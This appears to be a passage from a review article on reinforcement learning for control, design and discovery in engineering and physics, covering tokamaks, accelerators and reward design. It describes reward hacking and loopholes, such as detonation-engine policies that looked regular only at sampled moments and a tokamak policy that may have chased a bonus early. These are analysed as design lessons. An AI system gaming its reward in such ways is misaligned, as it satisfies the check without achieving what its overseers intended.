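# Reliability and oversight of reinforcement learning in science and engineering

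## Reinforcement learning and the tasks it is given in science and engineering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make actions with good outcomes more likely, without being told which action is right. The method became well known through board games and video games. Physicists now use it to steer particle beams and hold fusion plasmas in place, and chemical engineers study it for running reactors and supply chains. Combined with large language models, it has produced tighter mathematical bounds and faster computer code.

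Reinforcement learning and much of control engineering share a mathematical root in dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s for choosing a sequence of decisions that gives the best overall result. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the two fields then grew apart. Reinforcement learning researchers worked mostly in simulators, where a program can fail a million times without consequences, and they judged methods by benchmark scores. Control engineers worked on physical plants that a mistake could damage, and they expected a new method to come with a proof of stability. Anyone who puts a learned controller on a real machine is expected to provide both good benchmark scores and a proof of stability.

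### The vocabulary, with a tank of water

One example task is to keep the water in a tank at a level of one metre while it drains through an outlet at the bottom and fills through a valve at the top. The *state* describes the tank at a given moment, including its water level. The *action* is how far to open the valve. The *transition* is the rule for how the tank moves from one state to the next after an action. It is usually partly random, because the supply pressure varies or someone downstream draws water. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a chemical reactor, in which choosing a high coolant flow has a 90% chance of lowering the temperature from medium to low and a 10% chance of leaving it at medium.

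The *reward* is a number that rates the result of each step, for instance the negative of the distance from one metre. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Control engineers call the policy a controller. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, while control engineers minimise a cost, which is the reward with the opposite sign.

A state must include everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next (the Markov property). A raw sensor reading may not meet this condition, as Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. For example, the valve might feed an upper tank that drains into a lower one, where the lower level is the one that matters. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) uses this arrangement as a test case. The lower level alone is a poor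 description of the system, since the same reading can come before a rise or a fall, depending on how much water is in the upper tank.

The second tank also explains why the reward from a single step is a bad guide. What training tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now until the end of the run:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, $T$ is the step at which the run ends, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the rewards that count are mainly those within roughly the next ten steps, and with a $\gamma$ of 0.99, those within roughly the next hundred.

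Suppose the lower tank starts 20 cm short. One policy opens the valve fully, and over the next four steps the level is off by 4, 6, 8 and 5 cm, because the water stored above keeps arriving after the level has passed its target. A gentler policy gives errors of 10, 4, 1 and 0 cm. The fully open valve earns a better reward on the first step, −4 against −10, but its discounted return over the four steps, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, is −19.5, compared with −14.4 for the gentler policy.

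Training is a loop. The policy is usually a neural network whose initial parameters are roughly arbitrary, so at first the valve moves almost at random. The program records each state, action, reward and following state. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm estimates which actions led to a better return than usual from the same state, and it adjusts the parameters to make those actions more probable. The tank then returns to some starting level, and the loop repeats with the new policy. In the common *actor-critic* methods, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return, and the policy (the actor) learns from these predictions. The loop must keep some randomness, because repeating only the best action so far would never show whether another is better.

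That randomness is harmless in a simulated tank but can make a real one overflow. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating and cooling, says that learning directly in a building is often impractical because early exploration puts safety and comfort at risk. Engineers therefore often train in a *simulator*, a program that predicts how the physical system responds, and accept that the policy may do worse on the real system (the *sim-to-real gap*). There are exceptions, such as a policy at AWAKE, an accelerator experiment at CERN, that learned to adjust eleven settings on the live beam line in about half an hour, according to Anzalone's survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026).

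### How it differs from the alternatives

Supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, uses a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached. For the tank, it would need a table of levels with the correct valve opening for each, so somebody would have to know those openings already. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the answers, but its data depend on the policy that collects them, so a policy that never lets the tank run low gathers no experience of refilling an empty one.

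A valve on a real tank most likely has a *PID controller*, which Bloor and colleagues describe as dominant in basic regulation. It computes the action from the error $e$, the gap between target and measurement:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e \, dt + K_d \, \frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term opens the valve further when the water is lower. The integral term adds up past error, so it eventually opens the valve far enough to offset a slow leak that would otherwise keep the level slightly low. The derivative term reduces the valve opening when the level is already rising fast. The method is appealing because only the three gains need setting, but gains that suit a plant today may not suit it after the plant has changed.

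*Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025), a study of a drone that balances a ball, considers three possible reasons why a learned policy outperforms a PID controller: training finds better parameters than manual tuning does; a neural network can respond nonlinearly, whereas PID is linear; and a policy can use observations beyond the error. The study attributes the advantage to the extra observations.

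A fusion experiment gives a fairer idea of how learned policies compare with conventional controllers. EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, a compact machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its plasma is vertically unstable, so a coil must keep pushing it back into position. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on a simulation built from one plasma discharge and tested on a simulation of another, in which the plasma had to rise 50 mm, hold and return. The policy's time-weighted tracking error was more than twice that of the PID controller (14.1 against 6.7, in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s²), though it used about a third less coil voltage. Adding an integral term, one of the components of PID, outside the network reduced the error to 3.1, the lowest of all the controllers tested. On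 the real machine, the policy took over control in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, it typically held the plasma to within 1–5 mm on average, comparable to PID, and again with less effort from the coil.

The more demanding alternative is *model predictive control*. At every step it uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. For the tanks, that means solving a small optimisation problem each time the valve may move. An engineer can set a new target or limit and the next plan will respect it. Each plan also includes a forecast of the states ahead, which is why *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) calls such a controller highly interpretable. But someone has to supply a good enough model, and the optimisation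 has to finish before the next action is due.

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation in advance, during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations*, Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026) explain that training requires a large number of interactions, but afterwards each action needs only one evaluation of the policy, which takes little computation. Anzalone reports that at KARA, a storage ring in Karlsruhe, a network with a single hidden layer damps oscillations of the beam with a full cycle of 2.8 microseconds, which is too short for a fresh optimisation. However, the policy's behaviour depends on what it encountered in training, and Lee warns that it may fail where observations or dynamics differ substantially from that experience. The standard method also does not guarantee stability, or that the controlled quantity will settle exactly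 on target, and Bloor and colleagues conclude from this that industrial use calls for hybrids. In one hybrid they cite, a learned policy sets the economic schedule and a model predictive controller underneath enforces the limits. This is a form of *supervisory control*, in which the policy sets targets for lower-level controllers instead of driving the hardware itself.

### Control, design and discovery

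Holding a level is a *control* task. Training produces a policy, which then acts on a machine repeatedly. Errors show up on the machine, often quickly. If the coil fails to hold the plasma, the plasma is lost almost at once, but a policy that wastes a little energy on every step can go unnoticed for a long time.

In a *design* task, the product is an object that somebody will build. Anzalone describes a policy that lays out a calorimeter, a detector that measures the energy of particles, by placing one sensor layer after another. The policy receives a score, based on simulated particle showers, only when the layout is complete. In simulation, the resulting designs measured the energy of hadrons (protons, pions and their relatives) substantially better than a reference layout drawn up by people. An important error in the simulation may go unnoticed until a prototype or the finished detector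 takes data, after the money has been spent. However, engineers can spend months checking a design with slower and better simulations before it is built, which they cannot do with a running controller.

*Discovery* tasks produce a claim, a proof, an algorithm or a material. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define a discovery as any candidate that beats the best known score. Their system lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876 by constructing a step function. Anyone can recompute the bound from that function, which would expose any error. Other discoveries take longer to test. A proposed material has to be tested in a laboratory. In string theory, strategies learned by a policy suggested a structural result about families of particles, but the result was not established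 until a proof followed.

The categories overlap (a faster piece of code is as much a design as a discovery), but control and discovery require different things of a policy. A control policy is itself the product and has to perform well on average, or ideally every time, whereas a discovery policy is only a means of finding a solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generate 25,600 attempts per problem, and only one has to succeed, a failure rate that would be dangerous in a valve controller. Discovery needs a check good enough to pick out the one success, but a system that optimises hard against a check may find ways to satisfy it without achieving the aim behind it (*reward hacking*).

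### Two families of system

The EXL-50U policy has four layers of 256 units, or roughly 200,000 adjustable parameters. It trained for 100,000 steps, outputs a single voltage, and is useful only for that coil on that machine. Most learned controllers are also small networks trained for one machine or one narrow class of machines.

The other family starts from a large language model, which has broad knowledge and can write code, proofs or design proposals. Engineers add a *verifier*, a program that checks or scores each output. If the scores are used to update the model's parameters, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train an open model of about 120 billion parameters this way on one problem at a time, for around $500 per problem.

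Some of the best-known systems in this second family do not train the model at all. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, stores past attempts and their scores, puts promising ones into the next prompt and asks a frozen language model to improve on them. Its predecessor, FunSearch, works in much the same way. Strictly speaking, this is search, not reinforcement learning. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out, the model does not learn from what the search finds, so the program improves while the model stays the same. AlphaProof does train its model, with the proof checker Lean as the verifier. Some systems combine the two approaches. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), for example, trains a small model to suggest directions that a stronger, frozen model carries out. The distinction between search and training, which press accounts tend to ignore, matters in practice because a flaw in the verifier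 corrupts the results of a search, but in training the model can also learn lasting habits from it.

Either family can take on the same task. Anzalone cites a comparison on the calorimeter problem and a related one. Language models working from prompts alone proposed valid and sensible detector designs. A small network trained by reinforcement learning produced better designs, though the best language models came close.

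### What a reported success leaves open

A reported success may not hold up in further testing. At ARES, a linear accelerator in Hamburg, researchers compared a learned policy with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning a system with few trials. In 300 simulated trials, the policy's final error was about ten times smaller. In 22 trials on the real accelerator, the gap was narrower, though the policy still did better in most of them. Both results favour the policy, but the real trials support a much smaller claim about its advantage than the simulations do.

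A policy that works well when first tested may become less reliable when conditions change. On the AWAKE beam line, policies that had needed only a few steps to set up the beam needed more when physicists tried them again weeks or months later, and some failed. The relation between the magnet settings and the beam had drifted, while the networks had stayed the same.

How easily a person can notice such a failure and step in depends on the task. In Anzalone's general scheme for accelerators, a human operator sets the target, monitors the machine and can override the policy. If the policy's output is a design on a screen, there is plenty of time to reconsider it. But nobody can approve the individual actions of a policy that acts every few microseconds, so in practice the operator can only decide what to ask for beforehand and when to switch it off.

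## Why more tasks have come within reach

The AWAKE policy that learned on a live beam line in half an hour is unusual. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions before the policy is usable. On a physical robot, that many trials take too long, wear out the hardware and can be dangerous. Most of the developments that have widened the range of tasks either reduce the time, wear or danger of each trial or improve the policy more with each round of training.

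### Faster simulators

Engineers can run many copies of a simulator at once, each from a different starting point, and pool the results for training. The time it takes to gather experience then depends on how much computing power they have, not on the speed of the real system.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a learned bidding system at the Chinese company Alibaba, which auctions advertising places next to its search results. The system covered a thousand advertisers and about 100 million auctions a day. Random bids in live auctions would have cost money, so the engineers built a simulator from complete logs of past auctions, which could be used to calculate what would have happened at any other bid. The simulator ran 200 billion auctions in about two hours on a thousand processors and forty graphics chips. Running that many auctions live would take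 about five and a half years.

A fast simulator is still limited by what it leaves out. In live tests, a bidding policy trained as if it were the only learner raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers who bid on different keywords. When a thousand competing advertisers used it at once, the gain fell to 6%, because each policy's bids changed the market for the others. Training with an additional reward shared by all the advertisers raised the gain to 13%.

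### Models learned from past experiments

Some systems have no simulator fast enough to train on. In a tokamak, for example, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma can break and reconnect. This tearing instability is the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma collapses and may damage the machine. Calculating from first principles whether a plasma is about to tear takes very large simulations. An agent can instead train on a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation, which in this case is a neural network fitted to records of past experiments.

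Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used this approach at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They labelled each phase of past discharges as stable or tearing, using the signal from magnetic sensors. They then trained a network to predict the state of the plasma 25 milliseconds ahead from its measured profiles and the planned control settings. The network predicts the normalised pressure $\beta_N$, which should be high, and the likelihood of tearing $T$, a number between 0 and 1. The reward combines the two:

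$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $k$ sets how much risk the policy may take. With $k$ at 0.5, a predicted pressure of 2 earns a reward of 2 if the likelihood of tearing is 0.4, but −0.1 if it is 0.6. This sudden drop makes training favour staying below the threshold over raising the pressure.

Each training step started from a plasma state drawn at random from the experimental records. It had five profiles, including electron temperature and pressure, each given at 33 points. The policy chose a total heating power for the particle beams and a triangularity, which describes how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. The surrogate predicted the result, and the reward was based on that prediction. On the real machine, the policy acted as a supervisory controller, and DIII-D's existing control system converted its two commands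 into coil currents and a power level for each of eight beams.

The team tested the policy under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, the international tokamak now under construction, where tearing is especially likely to end a discharge. With a conventional controller set to hold the normalised pressure at 2.3, an instability appeared at 2.6 seconds and a disruption ended the discharge at 3.1 seconds. Policies trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma stable until the planned end.

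The most cautious policy, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. It often cut the beam power to a lower limit that the operators had set for another reason and that was not part of training. When an instability developed at about 5.5 seconds, the surrogate could forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the power was already at the limit, so the policy could not cut it further. Another discharge under the learned policy disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, a fault that Seo and colleagues say was not directly related to the policy.

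Before the policy took over, all but one of the session's discharges had disrupted. The comparison is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of discharges in one session. Seo and colleagues also report that the policy reduced the likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of the unstable cases in a sample of 1,000 recorded states, but they estimated that likelihood with the same surrogate used to train the policy. The survival of the real plasma is better evidence because it does not depend on the surrogate being right.

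### Shared algorithms and software

Seo and colleagues used an existing learning algorithm to control plasmas. They connected their surrogate to Gym, an OpenAI software library with a standard interface in which the environment takes in an action and returns an observation and a reward. The algorithm, an actor-critic method called deep deterministic policy gradient, came from another public library, and they used a third to convert the trained network into code for DIII-D's control system. The algorithm is not specific to plasmas, and Alibaba uses it to reorder stock for more than 100,000 products on its shopping platform Tmall.

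These algorithms can handle large problems because they use neural networks. Dynamic programming in its simplest form stores a value for every possible state in a table. The DIII-D policy observes 165 numbers, and even with ten levels for each, the table would need $10^{165}$ entries. A network instead estimates the value of a new state from what it has learned about others. Botteghi and colleagues credit deep networks with making high-dimensional problems tractable.

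A standard algorithm still needs tuning. Rawat reports that in Alibaba's case, the engineers had to try 17 combinations of settings before deep deterministic policy gradient beat a competing method, and 32 for proximal policy optimisation, another widely used algorithm. They then built in a rule from inventory theory, so that the network chooses a target stock level and the order is that target minus whatever is already in the warehouse or on its way. With this rule, the two algorithms needed 11 and 7 combinations. The learning algorithms hadn't changed, so the reduction came from what people already knew about managing stock.

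### Policies that take the target as an input

A policy trained for a single target needs retraining when the target changes. One way to avoid this is to include the target in the policy's observations. During training, the program picks a new target at random for each run and rewards the policy for getting close to it. The resulting *goal-conditioned* policy can also pursue targets that were not used in training, provided they lie within the range of those that were. Botteghi and colleagues describe a similar technique, in which a policy that receives a system's physical parameters as inputs can adapt when they change.

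Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a goal-conditioned policy for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, entirely in simulation. Before an experiment, physicists plan how the plasma's current, density and shape should develop. Testing a new plan in a simulator usually means retuning the controller first, but this policy takes the plan as an input and needs no retuning. It starts with a small plasma resting against the inner wall, enlarges it and detaches it from the wall. The detached plasma is called *diverted* because the magnetic field guides escaping particles to a part of the vessel built to receive them.

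In a test on 1,024 plans that varied eleven quantities, the policy produced a diverted plasma in 86% of cases and kept it diverted to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. The results depended heavily on the target current:

| Target current | Plasma became diverted | Stayed diverted to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |

Adishchev and colleagues conclude that everything below 300 kA is reliably reachable. That is true of reaching the diverted state, but about a quarter of those runs did not hold it to the end. They believe the failures at higher currents involve plans that are not feasible without external heating. They may be right, but no other controller attempted the same plans, so we cannot tell from the test whether the targets were impossible or the policy fell short. They also say a conventional controller can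 track its targets more accurately, and they recommend using the policy to plan experiments, not to run the machine.

### How far fusion research has spread

Adishchev and colleagues cite reinforcement learning studies on seven tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U, KSTAR and JT-60SA. The studies cover magnetic control, plasma pressure, the avoidance of instabilities and the safe shutdown of a discharge. Some are experiments and others are simulations, so the list does not show that a learned policy has controlled all seven machines.

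Learned policies have acted on real plasmas in at least three of the seven machines. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that commanded the full set of control coils at TCV, in Switzerland. The tearing controller ran on DIII-D, and the vertical position controller described earlier ran on EXL-50U. The EAST planning policy and a 2026 policy for a different magnetic configuration on EXL-50U have run only in simulation.

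### Language models

Unlike the small networks described so far, a large language model starts a new task with broad knowledge, so its first attempt is often sensible. It can also write a control program, run it, read the error messages and revise it. If a verifier scores the result, no human has to judge it.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured how well general-purpose models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. By comparison, a network trained from scratch may need millions of practice interactions.

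How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they decide what the robot should do and a pretrained controller handles the movement. The top two entries in an NVIDIA benchmark of simulated robot manipulation are both built around language models. The first completed 2,579 of 3,000 episodes (86%), and the second completed 57%.

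### Growth in research and growth in use

These results show that researchers can attempt more tasks, but they give little information about how many learned controllers are in regular use. Ter and colleagues describe a readiness scale for robots from 0 (policies tested only in simulation) to 5 (commercial products). The humanoid test would be at level 0, and so would the EAST policy if the scale covered tokamaks.

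In a chapter on deployment, Rawat finds that field applications outside robotics and games are rare and that few are adequately documented. Rawat counts a deployment as confirmed only if it is clear what the learned component controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards surrounded it and how its effect was measured. Almost all the cases that qualify come from a few large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and the ride-hailing firm DiDi. The only operator from outside the technology industry is a Chinese budget hotel chain.

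Most of the learned components are small parts of systems that already worked. At DiDi, a conventional algorithm still matches drivers to passengers every two seconds, and reinforcement learning only estimates the value of having a driver in a given place later on. Meta used reinforcement learning to tune a few dozen parameters of an existing rule for bidding in advertising auctions, then discarded the neural networks used in training. In a live test over about 50 billion ad impressions, the tuned rule improved the platform's performance metric by 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%.

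Rawat puts the typical gain over an established method at one or two percent in deployment. Such a small gain is worthwhile only at enormous scale, which helps explain why the deployments cluster in a few firms. These firms also have detailed logs to learn from, engineers to maintain the system and an existing method to fall back on. Studies based on simulations or historical data report much larger gains, from tens of percent to more than a hundred. They cover different tasks from the deployments, so the difference does not measure how much a given policy loses in practice, but it is a good reason not to treat a large simulated gain as a forecast.

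Google's data-centre cooling is a well-known example of AI in industrial control, but Rawat does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. For cooling, the survey relies on live trials in two commercial buildings, where a learned policy chose the cooling plant's settings and handed control back to the existing system when it found no safe action. Running on alternate days over about three months, the policy used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are well above the typical gain, but they come from a trial in only two buildings.

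The survey probably misses some industrial use, since it depends on what companies publish and was written for economists. For example, it includes no chemical plants, although a learned policy has controlled part of one at Yokkaichi in Japan. Including robots might not add many cases of learned control, because the large majority of industrial robots now deployed follow scripted routines or are operated remotely, according to the research group Epoch AI. There is therefore much stronger evidence of growth in the range of tasks that researchers attempt than in the number of learned controllers in daily use.

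### What makes a task tractable

In the successful cases, a program or an instrument can score each attempt quickly, and the score is close to what people want. Failed attempts do little harm, either because they happen in a simulator or because the real system can tolerate them. The policy also receives enough information about the system's state to choose good actions. Rawat adds that actions must affect later conditions, since simpler methods are sufficient when each decision is independent of the others.

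Mistakes in steering the proton beam of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, can cause serious damage. At a 2025 panel reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a person does this job in real time. A learning system could in principle take over, but one error could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, advised using the method where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

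Healthcare and macroeconomic policy are absent from Rawat's list of deployments. Experiments on patients or national economies are rarely cheap or safe, and the results can take years to appear. Other tasks are held back because the system is hard to measure. Botteghi and colleagues mention controlling urban air pollution as a possible application, but warn that sensing the full state of a large physical system may be extremely expensive or impractical. A policy for a city's air would have to act on readings from a limited number of places.

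A method that worked on one machine may be hard to repeat on another, such as ITER. The DIII-D surrogate learned to predict tearing from a long record of discharges, including many in which the plasma tore. ITER has no such record yet, and its operators cannot collect failures in the same way because, according to Seo and colleagues, even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the components facing the plasma. A controller for ITER will therefore have to rely much more on simulations and on data from other machines.

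## Turning an engineering aim into a reward

An engineering aim usually has several parts, but training needs a single number. In the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for testing controllers, the controller has to move the plant's output from, say, 50 to 70 while keeping energy consumption and mechanical wear low. The benchmark's standard reward counts only consumption and wear, which encourages inaction, as Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A reward based only on the squared error does not penalize control effort, so the policy swings the controls between extremes.

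Gu and colleagues combined all three parts in a weighted sum, where $C$ is consumption and $F$ is wear:

$$R = -\left[\left(\frac{\text{target} - \text{output}}{10}\right)^2 + 0.005\,C + 0.005\,F\right]$$

The scaling was necessary because the raw squared error can be around 4,900 when consumption is around 400. The weights also determine how the policy trades error against consumption. An error of 5 units carries a penalty of 0.25, the same as 50 units of consumption, so a policy benefits from accepting that error whenever doing so saves more than 50 units. Likewise, when a language model's answer has to pass several automatic checks, a weighted sum specifies how gains on one check make up for losses on another, according to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026).

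Even with a sensible reward, training may not find the intended behaviour. Gu and colleagues trained 50 policies with the best of their three algorithms, and some got stuck on poor solutions, including one that drove the output to 100 instead of 70.

### From errors to scores

The EAST start-up policy that Adishchev and colleagues trained in simulation has about ten aims at any one time. It has to follow targets for the plasma's current, density, position and boundary while keeping the coils within their limits. Once the plasma is diverted, it also has to hold two *X-points*, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, in the right places. The errors are in different units, so Adishchev and colleagues convert each error $d$ into a score between 0 and 1:

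$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (d/\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a margin chosen for each quantity, not the discount factor, which has the same symbol. An error equal to the margin scores 0.5, an error of a third of the margin scores 0.9, and an error of twice the margin scores 0.2. The margin for the plasma current is 50 kA, so an error of 17 kA scores about 0.9.

With this formula, any reduction in the error raises the score, even far from the target. A reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise would give no credit for getting closer. Bloor and colleagues warn that such a reward gives a policy little to learn from early in training, when it rarely succeeds, but add that distance-based rewards can lead training towards a suboptimal strategy.

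The margins also affect how accurate the policy becomes. For the X-points, the margin is 30 cm, so the policy's typical error of about 8 cm already scores 0.93, and eliminating that error would add only 0.07. Adishchev and colleagues expect tighter margins and longer training to improve control.

A stricter score can also hinder learning. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in simulations of the TCV tokamak. When the policy only had to hold a plasma in its starting shape, a stricter score cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. In a harder task, the policy had to create two X-points and bring them together. Using the stricter score from the start raised the X-point error from 0.67 to 1.20 cm, because the score stayed near zero until an X-point was almost in place. The stricter score worked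 much better in a second round of training, after the policy had already learned the task. The error fell to 0.29 cm, compared with 0.54 cm for the same amount of extra training under the original score. These figures are averages over five training runs.

*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes how to avoid the problem another way, by adding two reward curves. The broad curve rewards the drone for approaching the target, and the narrow one rewards final accuracy.

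### Combining the scores

Adishchev and colleagues combine the scores with a smooth minimum, a weighted average in which the lowest scores have the largest weights:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\beta r_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}, \qquad \beta = -5$$

With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the weight on the lowest score is about 0.94. The smooth minimum is 0.24, while the plain average is 0.67. The difference matters most when a policy could improve one score at the expense of another:

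| Scores | Plain average | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Perfecting the two good scores while the bad one gets worse gives the same plain average as improving the bad one. Under the smooth minimum, the first change halves the reward and the second raises it by almost half, so the policy cannot make up for a badly missed target by doing better on the others. The effect is weaker with more scores. For example, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 give a smooth minimum of 0.35.

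*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the same smooth minimum, also with an exponent of −5. Tracey and colleagues, who used a similar formula at TCV, warn that a strongly negative exponent can make exploration harder. A more accurate plasma boundary might have helped their policy discover how to form the second X-point, but improving the boundary hardly changed the reward while the X-point score was very low.

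A plain average can still produce a usable controller. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged three scores, for the plasma's current, radial position and vertical position. On the real machine, the policy kept the radial position within 5 mm of its target on average, compared with 16 mm for PID. Its average current error was about the same as PID's, but its largest was 32 kA, compared with 19 kA for PID. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy prioritized radial position. However, the three scores had equal weights, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of averaging because it uses only one discharge per controller.

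The same experiment gives clearer evidence of what happens when a reward leaves something out. The reward did not include the plasma's shape, and the policy let the currents in several shaping coils fall to nearly zero. The policy also relied heavily on one pair of position coils, and Guo and colleagues say this reliance could reduce vertical stability in higher-performance plasmas.

Scores can also be multiplied. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which waves of burning fuel travel around a ring-shaped chamber. They multiplied scores for properties that were all necessary and averaged scores for those that were independently desirable. Their earlier rewards had loopholes. Some policies produced wave patterns that looked regular at the end of each action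 but not in between. A chamber at high pressure with no detonation waves also scored well for stability and symmetry. They closed these loopholes by scoring the whole interval, penalising flat patterns and giving half the reward for having the right number of waves.

### Ending a run early

The EAST simulation stops a run early if the plasma is lost or strays too far from its targets, for instance if its current is off by more than 50 kA or an X-point by more than 20 cm. The policy then loses the rewards it could have earned in the rest of the run, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid failure without anyone having to choose the size of a penalty. Stopping early also saves simulation time on hopeless runs.

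The incentive to avoid emergency stops can be too strong. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a run ended whenever an expert triggered an emergency stop, but the reward for avoiding stops was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid them, and its success rate at the task collapsed.

Early termination also works badly with negative rewards, because a policy that would receive only penalties can score higher by ending the run sooner. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem. In its training method, breaking a limit raises the probability of termination, which scales down rewards and penalties alike. A robot that breaks a limit therefore receives a smaller penalty for wasting power. The study therefore makes every reward term zero or positive, as the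 EAST scores already are.

### A bonus for reaching the next phase

A policy can earn a good reward by holding a small plasma against EAST's inner wall and never trying to detach it. Adishchev and colleagues therefore add 1 to the reward at every step once the simulator has recorded ten diverted observations with a current above 100 kA. Since the smooth minimum is never more than 1, the policy then earns more per step for even a poorly controlled diverted plasma than for a perfectly controlled plasma on the wall.

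As a side effect of the bonus, the policy stretched the plasma vertically much faster than its targets required. In three runs that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the X-points formed after about 0.2 seconds, when the plasma's elongation (height divided by width) was already 1.8. A steady ramp from a circular plasma to the final targets at 0.6 seconds would have reached only about 1.3 by then. Adishchev and colleagues suggest that a smooth, stable transition may need this shape. But when the X-points formed, the current in all three runs had just reached about 100 kA, the minimum for the bonus, so the policy may have been collecting the bonus as early as it could. Both explanations could be true, and training with a different current threshold would help separate them.

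*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses *potential-based shaping*, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best, under standard conditions. The designer gives each state a value $\Phi$ and adds to the reward the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Progress earns a reward, but going backwards cancels it. The EAST bonus is different because it continues until the run ends. As intended, it makes an early transition worth some temporary error in shape and position.

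In the 1,024 test scenarios described earlier, 67% of the plasmas stayed diverted for more than 0.5 seconds. In the highest current range, 300–350 kA, 59% became diverted, but only 38% stayed diverted for at least 0.1 seconds and 28% lasted to the end, so most of the losses came soon after the transition. According to a rule that Adishchev and colleagues fitted to the results, a plasma with a target current of 350 kA was likely to become diverted only if its minor radius, roughly half its width, was above 34 cm. The tested range was 24–36 cm.

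### Limits as constraints

In the EAST simulation, the policy chooses how much to change each coil current, and the simulation restricts both the change and the resulting current to what the equipment can deliver. Commands are easy to limit this way, but a limit on the plasma's position or a reactor's temperature is harder to enforce because those quantities depend on how the system responds.

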